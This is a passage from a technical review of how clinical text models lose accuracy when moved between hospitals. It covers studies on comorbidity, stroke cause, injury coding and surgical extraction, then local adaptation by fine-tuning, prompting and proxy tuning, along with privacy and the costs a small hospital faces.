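The change was much larger for the Bern sleep clinic's model, from German records at a specialist clinic to English records at an American hospital. Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Mistral-24B, an open model, to find six conditions in the records of Swiss sleep patients: stroke, diabetes, abnormal blood lipids, high blood pressure, atrial fibrillation and disordered breathing during sleep. Its macro-F1 was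 0.92 on 250 Bern records and 0.88 on 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV.

Most of the fall came from lower recall. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model was less sensitive to how American hospital staff describe these conditions. Doctors in Bern often list several of the conditions together in a section on risk factors, and the model may have learned to rely on that.

The labels are another possible cause. In Bern, two doctors experienced in sleep medicine read each record, and a third settled their disagreements. For MIMIC, the researchers used the hospital's diagnosis codes. If the hospital coded a patient's high blood pressure but the summary never mentioned it, the model counted as having missed it. The true drop could therefore be smaller than four points.

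It is also hard to know how much of the model's skill came from the Bern fine-tuning. Mistral had presumably already been trained on a great deal of English, and general models recognise diabetes in discharge summaries fairly well. Running the original Mistral on the same 250 summaries would have shown how much the fine-tuning contributed.

### The cause of a stroke

Working out why a patient had a stroke takes more judgement than finding a diagnosis in a note. In *StrokeClassifier*, Lee, Schwamm and colleagues (2024) trained a model to choose among four causes: narrowed large arteries, a clot from the heart, disease of the small vessels, and other known causes. Software extracts medical concepts, scan findings and test results from each discharge summary, and nine conventional classifiers, rather than a language model, vote on the cause.

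The researchers had 1,932 usable summaries from Yale New Haven Hospital and Massachusetts General. They also trained separate models at each hospital and tested them at the other. Because they reported how well each hospital's models performed on its own data, readers can estimate the transfer loss in both directions.

| Trained at | Accuracy at home | Accuracy at the other hospital | Accuracy of the other hospital's own model | Approximate transfer loss |
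|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | 0.768 | 0.689 | 0.694 | 0.005 |
| Yale | 0.694 | 0.703 | 0.768 | 0.065 |

The Massachusetts General model transferred better than the Yale model when each was compared with a locally trained model. It did almost as well at Yale as Yale's own model, while the Yale model scored well below the local model at Massachusetts General. The Massachusetts General model's score dropped eight points at Yale and the Yale model's score rose slightly at Massachusetts General, but Yale's patients were harder for any model to classify.

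These figures are estimates because the home scores come from the best single classifier at each hospital, while the other scores come from a vote of nine classifiers. The two approaches were almost equally accurate on the combined data (0.747 and 0.744), so the mismatch probably has little effect on the estimates.

Lee and colleagues then tested the model trained at both hospitals on 405 summaries from MIMIC-III. Accuracy fell from 0.744 to 0.699, and they describe the overall reduction as less than 5%. This understates the decline, because a clot from the heart was the cause in 63% of the MIMIC patients, compared with 42% in the original data. A program that always gave that answer would have had an accuracy of 0.63 on the MIMIC summaries. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, fell from 0.629 to 0.467.

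Precision fell by about 35 points for two of the four causes, narrowed large arteries and disease of the small vessels. The model's predictions of narrowed large arteries were correct 72% of the time on the original data and 37% of the time in MIMIC. Much of this drop came from lower prevalence, as the share of patients with this cause fell from 28% to 11%. The published error rates imply that sensitivity also fell from 0.67 to 0.61 and specificity from 0.90 to 0.87. If both had stayed the same, the change in prevalence would have reduced precision to about 45%. The remaining eight points come from the model's lower sensitivity and specificity on the new summaries.

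A doctor who accepted the model's answer might consider surgery on a neck artery when the patient needed a drug to prevent clots from forming in the heart.

The MIMIC summaries were also older, from 2001 to 2012. A single neurologist judged the cause of each stroke in them, whereas at least two had agreed on each case in the original data, so some of the apparent errors could be disagreements between neurologists.

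### Injury codes at two hospitals in Chongqing

Accuracy fell by 18 points on the task closest to diagnosis coding. The Abbreviated Injury Scale gives each injury a code for its location, type and severity, and coders need training to apply its rules. In *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Chinese language model to assign these codes from the diagnosis, injury description and other entries in the trauma database at Daping Hospital in Chongqing. They then tested it on records from the Chongqing Emergency Center.

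| Measure | Daping Hospital, 2,389 records | Emergency Center, 244 records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.897 | 0.713 |
| AUROC | 0.997 | 0.859 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.843 | 0.680 |

The model was wrong about 10% of the time at the hospital where it was trained and 29% of the time at the second hospital. Tang and colleagues nevertheless describe its ability to generalise as high. With only 244 records from the second hospital, the accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.77, all far below the 0.897 at the training hospital. Macro-F1 is less certain, because the 244 records contain 83 different codes, or about three examples of each.

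Time is unlikely to explain the fall in performance. The model was trained on Daping records up to the end of 2022 and had already handled newer ones from the same hospital, dated 2023 and 2024.

Differences in coding habits are a more likely cause. Tang and colleagues note that these codes often depend on the coder's judgement and can differ between institutions. At Daping, one doctor assigned each code and another checked it. If the Emergency Center's coders interpreted the rules differently, the model's score would drop even when it followed Daping's practice correctly. Staff may also fill in the descriptive fields differently.

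For a hospital that plans to import a model for coding discharge summaries, this result is more relevant than the one for heart failure, because in both coding tasks the correct answer depends on rules and how local staff apply them, as well as on the content of the note. But the fall in Chongqing isn't a forecast for diagnosis coding, which uses longer texts and a different catalogue.

### Hospitals in the same health system

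A heart surgery model performed as well on common procedures at two hospitals it was not trained on, but it was tested only within one health system. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, trained a small language model to extract the procedures performed, such as heart valve replacement, from surgeons' reports. The training reports came from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus. The model's F1 was 0.886 there, 0.887 at Hillcrest and 0.924 at Fairview, two smaller Clinic hospitals.

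The researchers argue that these were real tests of transfer because the three sites practice relatively independently and some surgeons work only at the smaller hospitals. The mix of operations also differed, with coronary bypass making up 47% of the cases at Hillcrest and 46% at Fairview, compared with 35% at the main campus.

But the hospitals had much in common. All three contributed to the same surgical registry, which defines every item the model had to find, and the Clinic had converted the registry's successive versions to a single format. Before the model read a report, software used the section headings to pick out the relevant parts, which could fail at a hospital with different headings. The reports were also similar in length at each site, around 580 to 600 words.

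The mix of operations at the smaller hospitals may have made the test easier. The model recognised bypass surgery very well (F1 0.95) but was much worse at aortic valve repairs (0.62), which were less common at those hospitals. The comparison between sites left out rare procedures because the smaller hospitals had too few of them. The model's average F1 across all the rare procedures was only about 0.30.

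A health system that wants to train a model at its largest site and use it at the others can treat the smaller hospitals as new ones, but an outside buyer can't, because its surgeons, registry staff and record templates would all be different.

*Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a study from New York University and NYU Langone, evaluated ClinicLLM, a model trained only on one hospital system's notes. The researchers chose that system because its hospitals vary in their patients' health and social circumstances and in the complexity of their notes. A test like this can show whether a model performs worse for some of the system's own patients, but not how it would perform with another system's templates and record-keeping.

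### Generated reports

Transfer is harder to measure for a model that writes text, because two good reports on the same patient may share few words. The review by Bednarczyk and colleagues found that summarisation studies seldom try to measure it.

The usual automatic scores change by very different amounts for the same change in quality. In *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild*, Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun (2026) built CELM, a model that writes reports on EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). They used 9,922 reports from two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's. Their measures included ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a generated report shares with the neurologist's, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning.

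At Massachusetts General, CELM scored 0.557 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, 83% higher than the best alternative's 0.304. On BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, it scored 0.870, only 9% higher than the best alternative's 0.798. Six experts who compared CELM's reports with those from two of the alternatives strongly preferred CELM's, so the small difference in BERTScore accompanied a difference in quality that people could easily see. A model's reports could therefore be much worse at a new hospital even if its BERTScore fell by only a few hundredths.

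ROUGE-1 has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise its score by using the hospital's standard phrases. To check for this, the researchers gave CELM the EEG of a different patient at Brigham and Women's. ROUGE-1 fell from 0.641 to 0.390 and BERTScore from 0.876 to 0.544, which they take as evidence that the model relies on the recording as well as on templates.

General models that had never received the recording mostly had BERTScores above 0.7, so an average of 0.544 probably includes many outputs with no usable report. Both scores fell by almost the same proportion, as they would if nearly four in ten outputs failed completely and the rest scored about as well as before. In that case, many reports on the wrong patient's EEG matched the neurologist's wording as closely as reports on the right one. This could happen if much of the wording is standard and many recordings are normal.

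A model that has learned one hospital's phrases would score lower on word overlap at another hospital even if its findings were correct. CELM's scores at the two Boston hospitals don't measure that drop, because both hospitals also supplied training data. A useful transfer test would have neurologists check the findings, such as whether the recording is abnormal and which side of the brain is affected. The researchers did this for 30 reports and found that CELM often called mildly abnormal recordings normal.

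### Missing comparisons

Researchers at Bern and Yale could get MIMIC's notes to test their models on, but a team that has trained a model on MIMIC can't get Bern's records in the same way. Tests therefore tend to measure transfer from private notes to public ones, while a hospital that adopts a MIMIC-trained model needs evidence of transfer from public notes to its own. Transfer loss can depend heavily on direction. Between Yale and Massachusetts General, the estimated loss was more than ten times as large one way as the other.

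Public notes can also come with less reliable labels. The Bern model was scored against billing codes on MIMIC, and StrokeClassifier was scored against one neurologist's opinion. A model can score lower on such a test even if it reads the notes just as well.

The other weakness is the lack of a model trained at the target site. Without one, the macro-F1 of 0.88 on MIMIC doesn't show how much performance the Bern model lost in transfer. If the same model fine-tuned on MIMIC summaries also scored 0.88, the loss would be zero, and if it scored 0.95, the loss would be seven points. MIMIC-IV has more than enough discharge summaries for this comparison, but the 244 records in Chongqing were too few to train a model on 83 codes.

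Some studies report on generalisability without testing a trained model in a new setting. *The Foundational Capabilities of Large Language Models in Predicting Postoperative Risks* (2024) developed a method for predicting complications from notes at one hospital, then repeated the training on data from another setting, where fine-tuning again improved the predictions. This result is useful to a hospital that plans to train its own model by the same method, but it isn't evidence that the first hospital's model would work there.

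The table lists the tests in which a trained model did move. "Public" includes datasets that require an application.

| Study and task | Direction | Target sample | Score at source | Score at target | Model trained at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posada and colleagues, patients' names (recall) | Stanford to i2b2, private to public | 1,304 notes | 0.88 | 0.79 | None |
| Posada and colleagues, hospital names (recall) | Stanford to i2b2, private to public | 1,304 notes | 0.79 | 0.39 | None |
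| *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes*, five diagnosis codes (AUROC) | MIMIC-III to i2b2, public to public | 1,118 notes | Comparable to target | Comparable to source | None |
| Sumsion and colleagues, heart failure (AUROC) | Beth Israel to Massachusetts General, private to private | 1,400 notes | Pooled only | 0.968 | 0.968, trained and tested on both hospitals |
| Sumsion and colleagues, heart failure (AUROC) | Massachusetts General to Beth Israel, private to private | 1,400 notes | Pooled only | 0.927 | 0.968, trained and tested on both hospitals |
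| Deng and colleagues, six conditions (macro-F1) | Bern to MIMIC-IV, private to public | 250 summaries | 0.92 | 0.88 | None |
| Lee, Schwamm and colleagues, cause of stroke (accuracy) | Yale and Massachusetts General to MIMIC-III, private to public | 405 summaries | 0.744 | 0.699 | None |
| Lee, Schwamm and colleagues, cause of stroke (accuracy) | Massachusetts General to Yale, private to private | 930 summaries | 0.768 | 0.689 | 0.694 |
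| Lee, Schwamm and colleagues, cause of stroke (accuracy) | Yale to Massachusetts General, private to private | 1,002 summaries | 0.694 | 0.703 | 0.768 |
| Tang and colleagues, injury codes (accuracy) | Daping to Chongqing Emergency Center, private to private | 244 records | 0.897 | 0.713 | None |
| Lee, Sharma and colleagues, heart operations (F1) | Cleveland Clinic main campus to two smaller sites, same system | About 15,000 patients at each site | 0.886 | 0.887 and 0.924 | None |

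## Adapting a model with a small amount of local data

If a model trained on a substitute dataset such as MIMIC is inaccurate on a hospital's own notes, the hospital usually trains it further, on its own computers, with a few hundred local examples. The alternatives are to accept the lower accuracy or train a new model from scratch. The existing model already handles medical shorthand and the general task, so the local examples mainly have to teach it the hospital's habits.

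### The order of work

The hospital that wants its discharge summaries coded could adapt a MIMIC-trained model in these steps:

1. Draw a test set before doing anything else. The hospital picks recent summaries at random and keeps those patients out of the training data. With 200 test notes and an accuracy of 80%, the true figure could be about 5.5 points higher or lower, so a much smaller set would hide most of the gain from adaptation.
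2. Draw a second, separate validation set for making decisions during training. Choosing a model by its test score would make that score too optimistic.
3. Run the imported model unchanged on both sets, and read its mistakes in the validation notes.
4. Label local examples in stages, for instance 50, 100, 200 and 400. After each stage, fine-tune the imported model on all the examples so far, and train another model on the local examples alone.
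5. Stop when doubling the examples no longer produces a useful gain on the validation set.
6. Score the final model on the test set, then audit it for leakage before anyone outside the project uses it.

Reading a model's mistakes can save a lot of labelling. Hartman, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes*, took a model that finds identifiers in MIMIC discharge summaries and ran it on MIMIC radiology reports. Its recall was only 65.7%, but 577 of the 597 identifiers it missed were the seven-digit record number at the top of each report. Adding one rule for that number raised recall to 99.4% without further training.

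### Learning curves for clinical notes

Hartman and colleagues also measured how many local labels a de-identification model needs. They started with a model trained on i2b2-2014 and added labelled names from three other public collections. The last column of the table is estimated from the average number of names per note.

| Target notes | Labelled names needed to beat the unadapted model | Notes containing that many names |
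|---|---|---|
| MIMIC discharge summaries | About 80 | About 9 |
| MIMIC radiology reports | About 20 | About 50 |
| Nursing notes | About 100 | About 400 |

The researchers had enough labeled discharge summaries to test larger amounts of local data. Above about 500 labeled names, a model trained only on the local labels was good enough that the imported model no longer helped. At about 1,000 names, or roughly 115 summaries, recall reached 97.1%, matching a model trained on the full local training set of about 810 summaries. Further labels added little.

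Names are an easy case because a discharge summary contains about nine of them. A hospital would have to read far more summaries to collect 1,000 examples of a rare diagnosis. The names were also invented to replace the real ones, and most of the notes came from Boston.

Kraljevic, Shek and colleagues (2023) ran a more realistic test at two London hospitals. In *Validating transformers for redaction of text from electronic health records*, they trained a de-identification model on about 2,100 documents from King's College Hospital, then moved it to Guy's and St Thomas' and fine-tuned it on about 260 documents there.

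| Identifier | Recall at Guy's and St Thomas' before fine-tuning | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dates of birth | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Telephone numbers | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Initials | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Hospital numbers | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The model already recognised names, and it learned hospital-specific formats from the local documents. At University College London Hospitals, where only about 112 documents were available for fine-tuning, recall was also high for most identifiers, but precision for names was 0.70. Kraljevic and colleagues conclude that 150 to 300 documents are enough. They didn't train a model on the local documents alone, so some of the success may not be due to the King's model.

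*Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT* (2020) reports an earlier study at some of the same hospitals. When a tool that finds medical concepts was moved from King's to University College London Hospitals, its F1 fell by 0.044. Training it on 499 local annotations, roughly a seventh of the number used at King's, brought F1 back to about the King's level. A mental-health trust, whose records differ more from those of a general hospital, needed about half as many annotations as King's.

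The public and local notes differed more in a study of a cancer hospital in Pakistan. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, fine-tuned medical language models to mark problems, tests and treatments, using either 152 American notes or 120 local ones. On local test notes, the best of these models, BioMegatron, had an F1 of 0.711 after the American training and 0.833 after the local training. For details of drug prescriptions, the scores were 0.780 and 0.915. The two training sets were similar in size, so their origin probably mattered more, although the local annotators may also have marked the start and end of phrases differently. The researchers didn't test the usual compromise of fine-tuning on the American notes first and the local notes second.

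In *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification*, Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately classifiers assign diagnosis codes when trained on different numbers of notes from one hospital. They trained a simple classifier for each of ten diagnoses, using BERT's numerical summaries of MIMIC-III discharge notes. With 600 notes, every classifier reached at least 95% of the accuracy it had with 10,000. That standard is lenient, because a classifier that is 85% accurate with 10,000 notes would meet it at 81%. All ten diagnoses were also common, with at least 6,000 notes each.

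### How much of the transfer loss adaptation recovers

Coded records allow larger tests because software can work out the labels, such as whether a patient died. Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, used seven public datasets from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria, most of them from intensive care. Their software turns each coded event into a short text and translates the Dutch and German words into English. A model called ReMed then selects the most relevant past events for each prediction.

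For every pair of datasets, the researchers trained ReMed on one and fine-tuned it on either 10% or all of the other's training data. Fine-tuning on all the data returned accuracy to about the level of a model trained on the target dataset alone, so importing a model brought little benefit to a hospital that could label all its records. With 10%, ReMed did about as well on average as an adapted model that used 48 variables matched by hand across the hospitals. Avoiding that work is a useful saving in staff time, but this is a weaker result than equalling a locally trained model. Ten per cent was also a lot of data, from about 540 patients in the smallest dataset to 7,900 intensive-care stays in the largest.

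Fine-tuning left a clearer gap in Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*. They predicted which sepsis patients would die in hospital after their first 72 hours in intensive care. These are the AUROCs on the target dataset:

| Source and target | Unadapted | Fine-tuned on target | Trained on target only | Share of transfer loss recovered |
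|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV to MIMIC-III | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.886 | 45% |
| eICU to MIMIC-III | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.886 | 27% |
| MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV | 0.847 | 0.857 | 0.879 | 31% |
| eICU to MIMIC-IV | 0.851 | 0.872 | 0.879 | 75% |
| MIMIC-III to eICU | 0.839 | 0.847 | 0.862 | 35% |
| MIMIC-IV to eICU | 0.844 | 0.857 | 0.862 | 72% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that training from scratch on the target dataset is best. The MIMIC-III results may exaggerate the advantage, because only MIMIC-III has nursing notes. Without notes, a model trained on MIMIC-III itself scored 0.857, close to the fine-tuned eICU model's 0.853. The models first trained on other datasets may have been nearly as good with measurements but worse at using a kind of text that was not in their original training data. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV also come from the same hospital, so moving a model between them mostly tests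 a change in period and available notes.

*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) took a model pretrained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and continued its pretraining on records from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children or from MIMIC-IV. The adapted model needed only 128 labelled examples per task to match the average AUROC of conventional models trained on all the local labels. It also matched models pretrained entirely on local records while using only 10% of those records in Toronto, or 40% in MIMIC.

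The figure of 128 counts only labelled examples, and the model had already trained on many unlabelled local records. The examples also had to include 64 patients with the outcome. Low sodium affected 92 of 37,960 children in Toronto, so finding 64 cases would mean searching about 26,000 records. Software can search laboratory results, but people might have to search notes themselves. At Columbia, an imported Stanford model did worse than conventional local models even with up to 100,000 local examples, so the Toronto result may not hold elsewhere.

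Some models need little adaptation. Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1, the NYU Langone model, on predicting readmissions in MIMIC. Fine-tuning it on MIMIC instead of NYU records improved AUROC by only 1.2 points. A general Llama model of similar size scored 2.5 points higher when fine-tuned on NYU's records than on MIMIC's, probably because NYU had more labelled examples.

Adapting a model to some hospitals can also make it less accurate at others. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of seven hospitals, found that fine-tuning on more data from community hospitals steadily lowered accuracy at academic ones. A health system with both kinds of hospital may need two adapted versions.

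### Prompting a model inside the hospital

A hospital can also run a model on its own machines, leave the weights unchanged and put its local knowledge into the prompt. For example, the prompt could define the hospital's abbreviations and include a few correctly coded summaries.

Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, automated much of this work for dental notes. Dentists labelled 19 kinds of information in 200 notes. Each candidate model, which had fewer than about 30 billion weights, then wrote instructions for finding one kind, tested them on some of the labelled sentences, and revised them for up to five rounds. It repeated this until it had 20 sets of instructions for each kind, and the software kept up to three of the best. For a new note, the model decided whether each sentence contained the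 information and, if so, extracted it. The software then combined the answers from the different sets of instructions.

The models' scores on their own prompts predicted their accuracy on this task better than general leaderboards did, so a hospital could use these scores to choose a model. But the best result, a micro-F1 of 0.864 on 1,000 other notes, came after the researchers also fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on the labelled notes. The first round of fine-tuning made the models find more but also extract too much. A second round, which trained them to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones, restored some precision.

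*Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports that prompts without worked examples failed to usefully de-identify emergency notes in Bordeaux. The team then fine-tuned its models with LoRA.

The Pakistani study's F1 scores for ChatGPT and the other models probably aren't comparable. They seem to favour prompting, since ChatGPT scored 0.910 for problems, tests and treatments without local training and BioMegatron scored 0.833. But ChatGPT's recall equals its accuracy in every test, which happens when recall is averaged across all labels and weighted by how common each label is, and the other models' figures don't follow this pattern. The locally fine-tuned models were more accurate, at 0.934 to 0.953 compared with 0.912 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT also ran in the cloud, so a hospital using it this way would have to send its notes outside.

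### Combining an old clinical model with a new general one

A hospital that already has an older clinical model can use it to adjust a newer general one without further training. Ronaghi and colleagues proposed this method, cross-architecture proxy tuning (CAPT), in January 2026. It uses three models: a new general model, an old clinical model, and the general model it was built from. The difference between the two old models isolates what clinical training changed.

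To choose each token, the software takes the new model's 20 likeliest candidates and converts each into the old models' vocabulary. It then scores candidate $i$ as

$$s(i)=\log p_{\text{new}}(i)+\alpha\left[\log p_{\text{clinical}}(i)-\log p_{\text{old}}(i)\right]$$

and writes the candidate with the highest score. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1, which amounts to multiplying the new model's probability by the ratio of the two old ones.

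One of the paper's examples is a plan for monitoring a patient after surgery on a blood-vessel graft in the forearm. The new model's first choice was "cardiac", and CAPT changed it to "perf", the start of "perfusion", or blood flow. Suppose the new model gives "cardiac" a probability of 0.30 and "perf" 0.10. If clinical training had halved the old model's probability for "cardiac" and quadrupled it for "perf", the scores would be equivalent to 0.15 and 0.40, and CAPT would write "perf".

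The researchers used CAPT to combine Qwen3-30B with Me-LLaMA, and compared the combination with Qwen3 alone on six tasks, with two measures for each. The combination did better on eight of the 12 measures. An automated grader considered 71% of its postoperative plans free of risk, compared with 63% for Qwen3 alone, but only 57% of its summaries of radiology reports, compared with 65%. Each test used only 100 or 200 examples, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

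All the test data were public, and several tasks used MIMIC notes. Me-LLaMA's training data included MIMIC-III, so the model may have had an advantage on those tasks that it wouldn't have on another hospital's notes. CAPT is local adaptation only if the old clinical model was trained on the hospital's own records, and the researchers didn't test that case.

### What adaptation changes about privacy

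Adapting a model with 300 notes exposes far fewer patients than training on an archive of 100,000, and all the work can happen inside the hospital. Using so few notes also makes it easier to justify the data as the minimum necessary under HIPAA. Continued pretraining loses much of this advantage because it needs a large share of the archive, even if it needs few labels.

The adapted weights still derive from patients' records, so the legal questions about weights remain. The 300 local patients may be no safer than they would have been in a larger dataset. Developers often train on a small dataset several times, and the Yale model memorised more with each pass. Differential privacy would reduce accuracy even more than usual with so few notes. The model may also retain text from the source site's patient records. If the source data is MIMIC, the hospital also needs permission to use the model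 for billing.

If the hospital uses LoRA, it can keep the small file of local changes inside and delete it later without losing the imported model.

A prompt with worked examples may contain patients' text, so the hospital has to protect it as it would a patient record. With CAPT, text that the old clinical model has memorised can still influence the output. Limiting the choice to the new model's 20 most likely tokens might reduce verbatim copying, but the researchers didn't measure leakage.

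### What a small hospital can manage

Computing power is often the smaller obstacle. In the Pakistani study, fine-tuning on the local notes to extract information took about an hour and a half on one rented high-end processor. But the models had at most 354 million weights. CAPT's three models have about 56 billion in total, which would need about 112 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. Renting a processor also means sending the notes outside the hospital, so the hospital would have to de-identify them first or have a suitable contract.

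Labelling is harder to arrange. Six clinical experts labelled the 200 Pakistani notes, and four dentists needed four rounds to label the 200 dental training notes. *An Automatic SOAP Classification System Using Weakly Supervision And Transfer Learning* (2022), a paper on sorting the parts of progress notes, points out that annotators need clinical training and that labelling a large dataset at every hospital would be extremely expensive.

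Hospitals can reduce this work by using labels they already have or by generating labels automatically. Coders have assigned codes to past discharge summaries, so a coding model needs few new annotations, although it will also learn the coders' mistakes. Staff at British hospitals redact records when patients request copies, and Kraljevic and colleagues suggest using those redactions as training data. *De-identification of clinical notes with pseudo-labeling using regular expression rules* describes 51 text patterns that a Korean team wrote to label identifiers automatically, but a model trained on those labels could also learn the patterns' errors.

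Software can also flag annotators' likely mistakes. In London, the researchers trained five models on different parts of the labelled documents and had people check every disagreement between a model and the annotators. About 90% of the annotators' mistakes were overlooked identifiers, which are easy to correct on a second look.

The hospital also has to repeat the tests when it changes its templates or record system, and a small hospital may have nobody with the time or skills to do this. It could buy an adapted model from a vendor, but it should still label its own test set of about 200 notes.
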